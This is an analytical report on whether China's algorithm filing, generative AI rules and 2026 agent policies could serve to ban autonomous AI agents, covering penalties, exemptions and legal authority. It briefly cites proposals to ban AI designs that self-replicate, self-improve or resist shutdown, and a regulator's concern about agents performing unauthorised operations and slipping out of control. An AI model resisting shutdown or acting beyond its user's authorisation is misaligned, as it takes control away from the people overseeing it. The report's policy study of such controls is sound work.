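# China's algorithm filing and generative AI licensing rules as a means of banning autonomous AI

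## The regulator, the filing system and the ban in question

Companies in China that offer AI services to the public must file them with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The requirement has covered recommendation algorithms, the software that ranks posts and products in an app, since 2022 and generative AI since 2023. Officials now test the models behind public chatbots and image generators before launch.

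Outside China, several researchers and politicians want to ban AI systems that act with little human control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes preventing the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and top-level intelligence, and building controllable tools instead. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rules out designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a forthcoming American bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligence and commit the United States to seeking agreements against it worldwide.

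A worldwide ban on autonomous AI would have to hold in China, where AI services already go through a filing and licensing process before they reach the public. Could the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) use that process to block autonomous AI? And would it stop only companies that sell to the public, or also a firm's internal systems and a programmer working alone?

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

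The CAC is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to May 2011, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set up an internet office inside its information office. The information office was also the party's external propaganda office. In 2014 the leadership merged the internet office with the staff of a party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping and gave it its present English name. Since 2018 the party has listed it directly under its Central Committee. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* describes it as the executive arm of a party commission that Xi chairs. In 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

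This ancestry helps to explain both the filing system, which grew out of worries about what people read and say online, and how freely the CAC can act. In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised 4.4 billion dollars in New York. It stopped the company from registering new users and ordered its apps out of Chinese stores. DigiChina notes that the share sale needed no Chinese approval under the rules of the time. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft that extended the rules to such listings. A year later it fined DiDi 1.2 billion dollars and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

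Companies have little recourse against such orders. DigiChina's study found no lawsuit against the CAC's central office. In 2019 a court held that the CAC's counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative body that people could sue. The Shanghai office did answer a suit in 2020, but the court dismissed it.

The national office has provincial and city offices below it. Article 3 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), makes the national office responsible for coordination across the country and the local offices responsible within their own areas. The police and the telecommunications and market regulators keep their own duties. Either the national office or a provincial one can grant a filing. The division of authority is less clear for generative AI. The pseudonymous analyst Bit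 Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, spoke to Chinese lawyers in 2024 and got conflicting answers. Some sources said provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said they forwarded the papers to Beijing. A national ban would presumably reach most companies through these local offices and could be applied unevenly as a result.

### Filing as an ordinary practice

Filing (*beian*) means giving an authority documents so that it has a matter on record. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) notes that Chinese officials relied on filing long before algorithm registers existed. A licence is stricter, and a business that needs one may not start without it. China's basic internet rules use both. Weixin's *Policy and Regulation Basis*, guidance for developers on the WeChat platform, reproduces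 the relevant article, under which commercial information services need a licence, non-commercial ones need only file, and a service that has done neither may not operate. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, mobile apps also go through a record filing with the industry ministry.

An ordinary filing can demand very little of a company. The law firm Pillsbury wrote in 2016 that foreign-invested companies could file their incorporation up to thirty days after receiving their business licence, and that officials processed the filing in three business days if the papers were complete and accurate.

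On paper, the 2022 algorithm rules let the regulator collect information about a service but not block it. A company files after launch, within ten working days of starting its service. The receiving office then has thirty working days to issue a filing number, and Article 25 lets it refuse only if the papers are incomplete.

Bit Wise found that generative AI was subject to two main procedures in practice. The original algorithm filing remained largely a formality. Under the newer large-model filing, officials test a public-facing model and can keep it offline until its answers satisfy them. A third, lighter procedure, registration or *dengji*, covers products built on a model that someone else has already filed. Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their security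 assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who thinks regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance. Pi and colleagues are closer to Sheehan and describe the system as pre-market approval, though they worked mainly from published documents and could not observe how officials check what companies submit.

This disagreement matters for a ban because a regulator that only keeps a list would need a new power to keep an autonomous agent off the market, while one that already withholds filing numbers could stop issuing them.

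### From 2018 to 2023

The filing requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", a phrase that predates the filing system. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates rules, in force since 30 November 2018, that require a security assessment from online services fitting that description. Forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and streaming all qualify, as does any other service that gives people a channel for public expression or could incite them to specific activities. The company assesses itself or hires someone to do it, and for a new service it sends the report to the local internet office and the police before launch. The checklist's eight items include moderation staff, real-name verification, user logs and technical help for investigators, but none concerns what the software might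 do on its own.

The recommendation rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and tied algorithm filing to the same phrase. The CAC published the first thirty filings that August, with entries from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the filings contained almost no information. The social network Weibo, for instance, said it ranked trending searches by adding three kinds of popularity and multiplying the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". The registry's user manual showed that officials were collecting more than they published, including the names and sources of training datasets and a security self-assessment, though apparently not the code. Sheehan and Du thought the registry would give officials a rough picture of the important algorithms, so that they would know what else to demand.

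The rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, sound, images and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extends filing to these services and to the companies that supply their technology. The provisions also require app stores to check a service's filing and security assessment, and to act against services that break the rules.

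The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies the existing security assessment and algorithm filing to generative AI, again where a service can sway opinion or mobilise people, and creates no new procedure (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The large-model filing developed afterwards, in practice. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

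Each time a new technology arrived, then, regulators extended the existing filing system to cover it. Pi and colleagues call the result expandable infrastructure. The draft rules on humanlike AI companions of December 2025 used the system again, and in May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy document on AI agents. Banning autonomous agents, rather than adding them to the filing system, would depart from this history. None of the four texts bans a type of AI system as such. The closest is a clause in the 2022 rules against algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

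### Two things called an agent

Chinese uses one word, *zhinengti*, for two quite different products, and English translations call both of them "agents".

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, with little or no human approval of each step. Advocates of a ban are worried about this kind of agent. A persona agent is a chatbot character that somebody has given a name, a personality and perhaps a backstory, and offered to other users of an app. It may do nothing except talk. Many of the official Chinese figures on "agents" taken down by platforms concern these characters. Even a large figure of this kind is not evidence that the authorities have ever stopped autonomous software.

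Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model produces text but has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between branches that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it calls tools, deciding how to use a function that a human has selected. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides which function to use, when to use it and whether to continue. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and control has passed from the human to the system. They argue that the risks grow with each level because the user cedes more control. They would forgo only the fifth level, and they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

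The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous AI is harder to draw than the scale suggests. Their table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include an everyday coding assistant that writes and runs a short script. Their text narrows the target to code "beyond predefined constraints", but a company could then define the constraints broadly and declare its agent semi-autonomous.

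### What a ban would need

A Chinese ban on autonomous agents would need a legal definition of them and the power to prohibit them. It would need a way to find violators, penalties that deter them, and some control over people who run the software themselves. The authorities would also have to want to enforce it.

An official in a city office must be able to apply the definition to a specific product, and existing proposals offer little help. Aguirre targets systems that combine three properties, so a highly autonomous but narrow system would be allowed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, targets systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither proposal defines an autonomous agent. The trigger in the Chinese rules fits even less well, because an agent that reorders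 warehouse stock has no obvious influence on public opinion, however little supervision it gets.

The American bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The Chinese filing rules govern services offered to the public, and the 2023 Measures expressly exclude companies and institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. This difference may matter less in China than it would elsewhere, because the DiDi affair suggests that the CAC can act on a weak legal basis and strengthen it afterwards.

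A filing system identifies companies that come forward, and app stores can catch some of those that do not, but anyone who means to break a ban will avoid both. Sanders and Casar would have a new agency monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle. Aguirre would instead track computing power, reasoning that only a handful of firms make the specialised chips.

The penalties differ widely, at least on paper. The American bill would impose up to 20 years in prison on individuals and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. China's 2022 rules cap the fine for failing to file at 100,000 yuan, unless another law provides for more or the conduct is a crime.

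Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and build an agent at home without dealing with a provider. The 2023 Measures count individuals as providers if they offer a service to others, but a person who runs an agent only for private use has nothing to file and doesn't need an app store.

The remaining requirement is the will to enforce, which Aguirre regards as the key element missing from any effort to keep such AI from being built. China also uses the filing system to promote the industry. The 2023 Measures give equal weight to development and security, and several local governments pay companies for completing the procedure. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm a company registers.

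## What the rules cover, exempt and punish

Filing is required when a service is open to the public and can sway opinion or mobilise people. The CAC and other agencies set these two conditions in rules they wrote without a vote of the legislature. Chinese law limits what agencies may forbid in such rules, and those limits would constrain a ban on autonomous agents.

### The trigger and Article 17

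A product can meet the condition about opinion and mobilisation even if public expression is only a side feature. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), adding a function such as a group chat, public account or mini program (a small app that runs inside WeChat) is enough. An agent that posts to its user's social media account would plausibly qualify.

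Officials have some room to decide whether an agent qualifies. Under the 2018 rules, a provider must repeat its assessment when new technology substantially changes the service, when user numbers jump or when illegal content spreads on it. An internet office or police force at city level or above can also demand an assessment in writing. A local office could therefore question an agent company without a new national rule, if it treated the agent as a service that mobilises people.

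The two duties in Article 17 of the 2023 Measures come from older rules with different deadlines. A provider of generative AI must complete a security assessment before launch but need not file its algorithm until afterwards. Neither of the older texts requires official approval before launch. If a security assessment report has gaps, the authorities can order the company to redo it.

Lawyers nonetheless advise clients to file first. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a law firm's guide, describes the 2023 Measures as requiring companies to complete the algorithm filing before a product enters the market. That requirement is hard to find in the wording of Article 17, but it matches what officials do under the large-model filing.

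The rules are also about information, so they fit poorly with software that acts. In DigiChina's translation, the 2022 rules cover five types of algorithm, but only when a service uses them to provide information to users. That limit applies even to "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms, which sound close to agents. The 2023 Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. An agent that books a train ticket produces text at every step, so a lawyer could probably bring it within that definition. But advocates of a ban worry about the booking itself, and none of these rules depends on how many steps a system takes before a person approves one.

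China is not unusual in this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policy in eight jurisdictions as of August 2026 and notes that existing instruments often do not directly address who has authority over an agent, who monitors it and who can intervene.

Article 23 of the 2022 rules could be a starting point for a ban on autonomous AI. It requires regulators to sort providers into grades, with stricter or lighter management for each, and one of the criteria is how far an algorithm interferes in users' activities. A regulator could use that criterion to put highly autonomous agents in the strictest grade. This would subject them to closer supervision but would not ban them.

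### The exemption, and the draft that lacked it

The 2023 Measures broadly exempt research and internal use. In AGORA's translation, the exempt bodies include companies, industry associations, research institutions and public cultural bodies, and the list ends with "etc."

The CAC's first version had no such exemption. The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft of 11 April 2023, covered the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public. It was stricter in other respects too:

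| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, plus public services | Public services only |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service | Only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take measures to improve accuracy |
| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months | Retraining, with no deadline |
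| Users | Providers check real identities | Providers sign an agreement with registered users |
| Fine of its own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Harshest order | Suspend or end the service | Suspend the service |

In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, thought that exempting research greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models, and that exempting internal use reassured the many firms that wanted to connect a model to their own systems to work more efficiently. They attributed the change to public comments on the draft. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a side-by-side comparison of the draft and final rules, also found the final duties more restrained. The Kobe University scholar 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the change a sharp turn from a control-heavy text to one that allowed more room for innovation.

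The Cyberspace Administration of China also made the change quickly. According to the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服務管理暂行办法* (2023), it adopted the final version on 23 May, six weeks after publishing the draft. Six other agencies, including the ministries for science and industry, then agreed to the rules, which were published in July. The agencies can evidently write a broad AI rule in weeks, and drop one just as fast when it interferes with companies' own work. A ban on autonomous agents would interfere with much of that work.

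Restoring the April wording would not produce a ban. The draft covered research and internal use, but it required companies to submit an assessment and file an algorithm only when they served the public. Most of its other articles applied to providers. The draft would therefore have covered an in-house agent without requiring the company to file anything.

The limits of the exemption are uncertain because the Measures do not define "the public". A company that lets other firms build on its model through a programming interface counts as a provider. Bit Wise reports, citing industry insiders, that officials read "public-facing" fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. So a firm that sells agents to other firms can't be sure it is exempt, even if consumers never see its product.

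The Measures also don't distinguish between the companies behind one product. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*, criticises them for calling everyone a "provider", from the developer of the underlying model to the firm that builds an app on it. An app company that relied on OpenAI's interface would have to prevent discrimination in training data it had never seen. The earlier deep-synthesis rules did distinguish service providers from their "technical supporters". Agents make the problem worse, because one company may train the model, another write the software that gives it tools, and a third run the app. If the agent empties somebody's bank account, the Measures don't specify which of the three should have prevented it.

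### Inspections and foreign services

Officials can inspect any service that the Measures cover. Article 19 requires a provider to explain, on request, where its training data came from, how it was labelled and how the algorithm works, and to give inspectors technical help. The 2018 rules let internet offices and the police follow up an assessment report with a joint visit to the company. If a service carries major risks, provincial authorities must bring in experts to review it.

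The deep-synthesis rules give officials a stronger power. If officials find that a service poses a larger information security risk, Article 21, in AGORA's translation, lets them ask the provider or its technical supporter to suspend updates, new registrations or other parts of the service. They do not have to show that the company broke a rule. Most agents built on language models would come under these rules because they generate text. An official who wanted to freeze a particular agent quickly would probably use this article. But it works case by case, and the risk has to be one of information security, which an agent that makes unwise purchases might not pose.

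The Measures provide for blocking foreign services. If a service from outside the mainland doesn't comply, Article 20 has the CAC notify the relevant bodies, which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The rules would let a compliant foreign service operate in China, but Pi, writing in 2023, found none that did. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda, report that the CAC is more cautious about domestic products that depend on foreign-hosted software, because it has no jurisdiction over the host and the software often lacks the content controls that Chinese rules require.

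The rules are less clear about a foreign model that a Chinese company downloads and runs on its own machines, where there is no foreign service to block. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models "that have lawful sources". Pi suggests that a model already in the Chinese register would count as lawful, but says the status of foreign open-weight models such as Meta's LLaMA is unclear. If the CAC read the article strictly, it could stop Chinese agent apps from using foreign models without writing a new rule.

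### Fines and other penalties

Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file first receives a warning and a deadline. Officials suspend its information updates and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (roughly 15,000 dollars) only if it refuses to comply or the circumstances are grave. A company that obtained its filing number with false papers loses the number and, in grave cases, faces the same range of fines. The 2018 rules set no fine for refusing an assessment. The authorities instead publish a notice of the service's risks and inspect it, then punish any other violations they find.

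The 2023 Measures dropped the draft's fine and refer to the penalties in existing statutes. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning or public criticism, order corrections and, as a last step, suspend the service. A company with millions of paying users would fear suspension far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

The larger sums are in the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) explains the increases partly as an effort to bring the law into line with China's statutes on data security and personal information. The maximum fines now look like this, going by CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a full translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, for the last three rows:

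| Breach | Maximum for a company | Maximum for a responsible individual | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to file an algorithm (2022 rules) | 100,000 yuan | None set | Suspended updates |
| Neglecting network security duties | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan | Order to correct |
| Failing to stop prohibited content | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan | Closure of the app, loss of the business licence |
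| Attacking networks or supplying the tools for it | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan | Up to 15 days' detention, bans from certain jobs |

The top fines apply only to exceptionally severe consequences. The Library of Congress (2026), in *China*, interprets the 10 million yuan fine for neglected security duties as applying to operators of critical infrastructure, and gives 2 million as the new maximum for other operators, up from 100,000. But the highest band in the translated article also covers ordinary operators, though its only example is critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

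These larger fines apply when a company leaves its network insecure or lets prohibited material circulate, not when it runs an unfiled or autonomous agent. An operator whose agent leaked a customer database could be fined millions of yuan. But an agent that worked for weeks without supervision and harmed nobody would break none of these articles, and if its maker had failed to file it, the fine would be at most 100,000 yuan. A ban on autonomous AI would therefore need its own penalties.

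A ban could, however, rely on a duty that providers already have. Article 14 of the Measures requires them to restrict or end service to users who use it for illegal activities, and to report those users to the authorities. If Chinese law made it illegal to run an autonomous agent, every company that sells access to a language model would have to watch for customers doing so.

### What an agency may forbid

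The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out who can make each kind of rule. The national legislature passes laws. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which the premier signs. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which their heads sign after an internal meeting. All the filing rules from 2018 to 2023 are departmental rules.

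Under Article 91, a departmental rule may not reduce the rights of citizens and organisations, add to their obligations or enlarge the issuing agency's own powers unless a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, provides the grounds. A rule that forbade companies to build or use a whole class of software would reduce their rights, so the CAC would need a law or State Council measure that allowed it.

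A ban on autonomous AI would have little basis in the statutes behind these rules. The 2023 Measures rest on the Cybersecurity Law and on statutes about data, personal information and scientific progress. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mostly commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also mentions ethical norms, risk monitoring and "security supervision". An official could try to base a ban on those words, but that would be an odd use of an article that ends by promoting the application of AI.

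Agencies also cannot create a licence through their own rules under the National People's Congress' *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003), in force since July 2004. Laws and State Council regulations can establish one, as can a State Council decision where necessary. Article 23 of the 2023 Measures accordingly requires providers to obtain a permit where laws or administrative regulations call for one, but does not establish any itself.

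China's basic internet rules, a State Council regulation, require commercial services to have a licence. The authorities have 60 days to approve or reject an application and must explain a rejection in writing, according to the English text at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. An AI company waiting for a filing number has no comparable right to a reasoned refusal on the merits, since the 2022 rules don't provide for one. When the CAC withholds a number until a model passes its tests, it operates something close to a licence that it had no power to write into its rules. This has worked so far, partly because companies have so little recourse against the CAC.

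Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry's rules can add warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling that the State Council sets. The small fines in the 2022 rules therefore don't prove that the CAC considers unfiled algorithms a minor problem.

The strongest form of real prohibition would be a law passed by the legislature, and only a law can create a new crime. A State Council regulation could forbid autonomous agents or require a licence for them, with serious fines, and would probably be the natural choice because the subject concerns so many ministries. The State Council normally publishes its drafts for comment but can decide not to. It could also issue a short decision and leave the details to the agencies, because Article 91 allows a departmental rule to be based on a decision. The CAC therefore cannot impose a ban alone, but a determined leadership would face little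 legal obstacle.

China could also add autonomous agents to its market-access negative list, which covers businesses that investors may not enter, or may enter only with permission. This would keep companies from selling agents but would work poorly against people who run their own. The quickest instrument is a joint notice from several agencies, which they used against cryptocurrency mining in 2021. A notice ranks below even a departmental rule, so it depends on other authorities using the powers they already have.

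Regulators could also achieve much of the effect of a ban through a technical standard. The Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet the mandatory parts of national standards. A mandatory standard requiring a person to approve every payment or deletion would take fully autonomous agents off the lawful market without banning all agents. But the law's fines for unsafe products cover only malicious programs, unrepaired flaws and abandoned maintenance, so enforcing the standard would require some other penalty.

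As of mid-2026, China had no comprehensive AI law to settle these questions. Pi noted that the State Council's 2023 legislative plan called for a draft. But when the legislature added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described a move towards sector-by-sector regulation. Agencies again issued the main texts of 2026, which covered agents and humanlike companions.

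### One agent, three users

Suppose a start-up offers the public an app with an agent that reads users' email, books their travel and pays for it. The 2023 Measures apply because the agent generates text for the public. Whether it can sway opinion or mobilise people is debatable, but in practice officials apply the large-model filing to public-facing generative products in general. According to Zhong Lun, a firm that builds a service on somebody else's technology must also complete the algorithm filing itself, even if its supplier has already filed. App stores must check the filing too. The authorities could stop this agent with their existing powers, by withholding a filing number or telling the stores to remove the app.

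Suppose a furniture manufacturer runs the same agent on its own servers, for its own staff. As long as it offers nothing to the public, the exemption in Article 2 applies and it doesn't have to file anything. The manufacturer still falls under the Cybersecurity Law, which counts any owner or manager of a network as a "network operator". It must keep network logs for at least six months, prepare for emergencies and protect its data, and it risks a fine if the agent causes a leak. The company decides how much the agent may do without approval. The agencies could repeal the exemption themselves, but to forbid internal use altogether they would need a legal basis from the State Council or the legislature.

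Different rules apply to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. They must submit to a national security review, organised by the CAC with other departments, when they buy network products that may affect national security. If they use a product that has failed the review or never went through it, the authorities order them to stop and fine them between one and ten times the purchase price. The authorities therefore already have a statutory power to prohibit agents that these companies buy. That power does not extend to agents that a bank's own programmers write, at least on the wording of the article, which concerns procurement.

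The third user is a programmer who downloads an open-weight model and lets it run errands for her from a computer at home. The exemption in the 2023 Measures lists only organisations, but she doesn't need it as long as nobody else uses the agent. Read literally, the Cybersecurity Law might still make her a network operator, because she owns a system of computers that processes information. Its duties, such as drawing up internal management systems and designating a person responsible for security, make little sense for a household.

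The Cybersecurity Law does apply to her if the agent does something that is illegal for anyone. Breaking into other people's networks, or supplying tools for that purpose, can bring up to fifteen days' detention and a fine of up to 1 million yuan even when it falls short of a crime. Publishing information for fraud or other illegal activities can also lead to detention. It is unclear how the police would treat a break-in that the agent attempted without her knowledge, because these articles were written with human conduct in mind.

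It would be easier to act against the sites where she downloads her software. The law already requires providers of software downloads to stop serving users who they know are distributing malicious programs or prohibited information, and to delete the material. The fine for failing to do so can reach 10 million yuan. Legislators could extend that duty to cover autonomous agents. New copies would then be harder to find in China, though the one on her computer would still work.

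## The 2026 policies on AI agents and how they could become a prohibition

The filing rules of 2018 to 2023 concern what a service shows or tells people. In 2026 Chinese agencies began to address software that takes actions. They issued a policy document in May, national standards in June and a licensing notice for phones in November, and companies signed two voluntary pacts. None of these texts forbids autonomous agents, but the May document sorts an agent's decisions by how much say the user has, and a regulator could use those categories as the starting point for a ban.

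### The Agent Opinions

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, gives a full translation. The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

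That definition describes autonomous agents much better than the older wording about public opinion does, but it has no threshold, so it covers both a phone assistant that orders lunch and a system that runs a factory for weeks. On the five-level scale of Mitchell and colleagues, it probably covers everything from tool-calling models upwards. A ban that used it unchanged would outlaw a lot of software that ban advocates are happy to keep.

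The Agent Opinions are a policy document, not a law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), a note from a policy consultancy, describes them as high-level opinions. The Opinions have no effective date or penalties, so an official could not fine a company for ignoring them.

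Some software vendors nonetheless tell customers that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, which is when the companion rules took effect. The mistake is easy to make because commentators often discuss the two together. *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer's overview by Zhao, presents the ethics, agent and companion policies as developments of July 2026, although the Opinions came out two months earlier.

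Item 6 matters most for a ban. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved to the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take on its own, but it doesn't assign any decisions to these classes. Geopolitechs lists the obvious candidates: placing orders, making payments, deleting files, emailing customers and approving loans. A rule on autonomy would consist mostly of assigning such decisions to classes, which the agencies have left for later.

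The same item gives users the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous decisions. This could mean only that users can review what the agent did and stop it. It could also mean that nothing important takes effect until the user has had a chance to object, in which case an agent that makes an irreversible payment while the user is asleep already violates the policy. Regulators could tighten the policy considerably by choosing the stricter reading.

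An agent must also stay within the scope of its user's authorisation, but the Opinions don't limit how broad that authorisation can be. Someone who tells an agent to handle all her email as it sees fit has authorised nearly anything it might do with her email. The requirement protects users from agents that disobey them, but not from handing over too much control.

Item 11 grades agents by where people use them and what they could affect. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. In daily entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves and report information, and platforms and industry bodies do most of the policing. The item doesn't list the sensitive sectors, but elsewhere the Opinions support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public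 security. Geopolitechs expects strict treatment of finance, government approvals and the courts as well.

The power to decide which uses are permissible is the closest to a power to ban, since regulators could leave a use off the list. But they must follow existing laws and regulations, so the legal authority for a ban has to come from somewhere else.

These grades would also miss much of what worries advocates of a ban. An agent that writes and runs its own code for an office worker is at the top of the autonomy scale, but it would probably fall into the lightly supervised group. The Opinions even promote software engineering agents that handle everything from requirements to testing. By contrast, a hospital agent that only schedules operations could face filing, testing and recall.

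Item 4 proposes to "explore" agent registration platforms. Developers would list an agent's digital identity and declare its capabilities, and others could look up who made it, how it is deployed, which protocols it uses and which compliance certificates it has. Despite the name, this is separate from the existing *dengji* registration. The platforms would be directories that help agents find each other, and nothing in the item would stop an unlisted agent from running.

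The Opinions leave room for prohibitions. In the bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism, the basic principles promise a governance system with "clear bottom lines and red lines". The Opinions name few such lines beyond things that are already illegal, such as fraud and automated attacks. In the questions and answers published with the document, a CAC official blamed agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions for privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control. The regulator therefore regards autonomy as a source of danger, and so far it has asked for guardrails, traceable records and tools that can detect and block an agent's misbehaviour.

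### Identity codes and phone licences

On 26 June 2026, the market regulator published the first national standard on connecting AI agents. State television described its aim as a unified identity system for all AI agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (People's Daily Online, 2026), on the licensing of preinstalled phone agents, lists the standard's seven parts as overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and the description, discovery, interaction and tool use of agents.

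An identity code lets a service check which agent it is dealing with and trace actions back to it. If every agent needed a code, the authorities could refuse codes to highly autonomous agents, and platforms could turn away any agent without one. However, the standard appears to be generally voluntary. The Opinions provide only for promoting the interconnection standards and reserve mandatory standards for particular sectors. An agent could also work without joining any network of registered agents by opening a browser and logging in with its user's password, which would make it look much like the user to the website.

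The industry ministry gave the codes practical importance on 6 November 2026, when it issued a notice on network access for devices with agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) describes the devices as phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms terminals with a preinstalled agent. Manufacturers already need a network access licence for such equipment. This is a true licence, established in the State Council's telecommunications regulations, so the ministry has a firmer basis for refusing one than the CAC has for withholding a filing number.

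The ministry now checks the agent along with the device. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must show during testing that the agent works properly with the device under the relevant standards. It must also pass a fraud-risk assessment and an evaluation of its anti-fraud functions. The agent should carry a unique identity code modelled on the national standards. After approval, the manufacturer must keep the device consistent with the licensed version, report major changes and submit to new tests.

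These controls continue after the sale. An online update can completely change an agent, and the Shanghai Securities News' *智能体终端准入新规落地* (2026) reports that some manufacturers used to push updates first and file the paperwork later. They must now give the ministry a plan covering an upgrade's timing, scale, users and safeguards. People's Daily Online adds that they submit a report after the upgrade, and that the ministry has experts evaluate it before the manufacturer formally offers it to users. This presumably means a limited trial before general release.

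The notice also lets other companies shut an agent out. App stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they accept calls from agents. An agent may not access an app whose developer hasn't agreed. If the few companies that run China's main payment apps declined, a phone agent would have trouble paying for anything, even if its owner wanted it to. The authorities could come close to banning autonomous payments by pressuring those companies to decline.

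So far, though, the ministry has licensed phones with AI agents. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reports that the first, a Nubia model with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, was approved in late August. Three Honor phones and one from STEPX, a subsidiary of the AI developer StepFun, followed on 29 September. Once their owners assign a task, these phones can open other apps and carry out a series of actions autonomously. The approvals show that a phone that acts autonomously across several apps can get a licence, but they don't show how many applications the ministry rejected or sent back for changes.

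The licence also covers only devices. A company can run an agent on a server without one, and the notice doesn't name laptops. An agent that a user installs after buying a phone would not go through the tests for preinstalled software, but the notice still forbids app stores to offer versions that don't suit the device and makes them fix or remove products that fail its requirements.

Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, told the Shanghai Securities News that independent security audits should become a mandatory national standard for agents seeking network access. If regulators adopted this, auditors could check for an approval button as easily as for a security flaw.

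### The industry pacts

One of the two sets of promises companies made in 2026 was a pact on personal data in agents. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other firms signed it in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The China Internet Association drew up the pact to standardise how agents collect, process and use such data. An agent could comply fully with it while acting for days without supervision.

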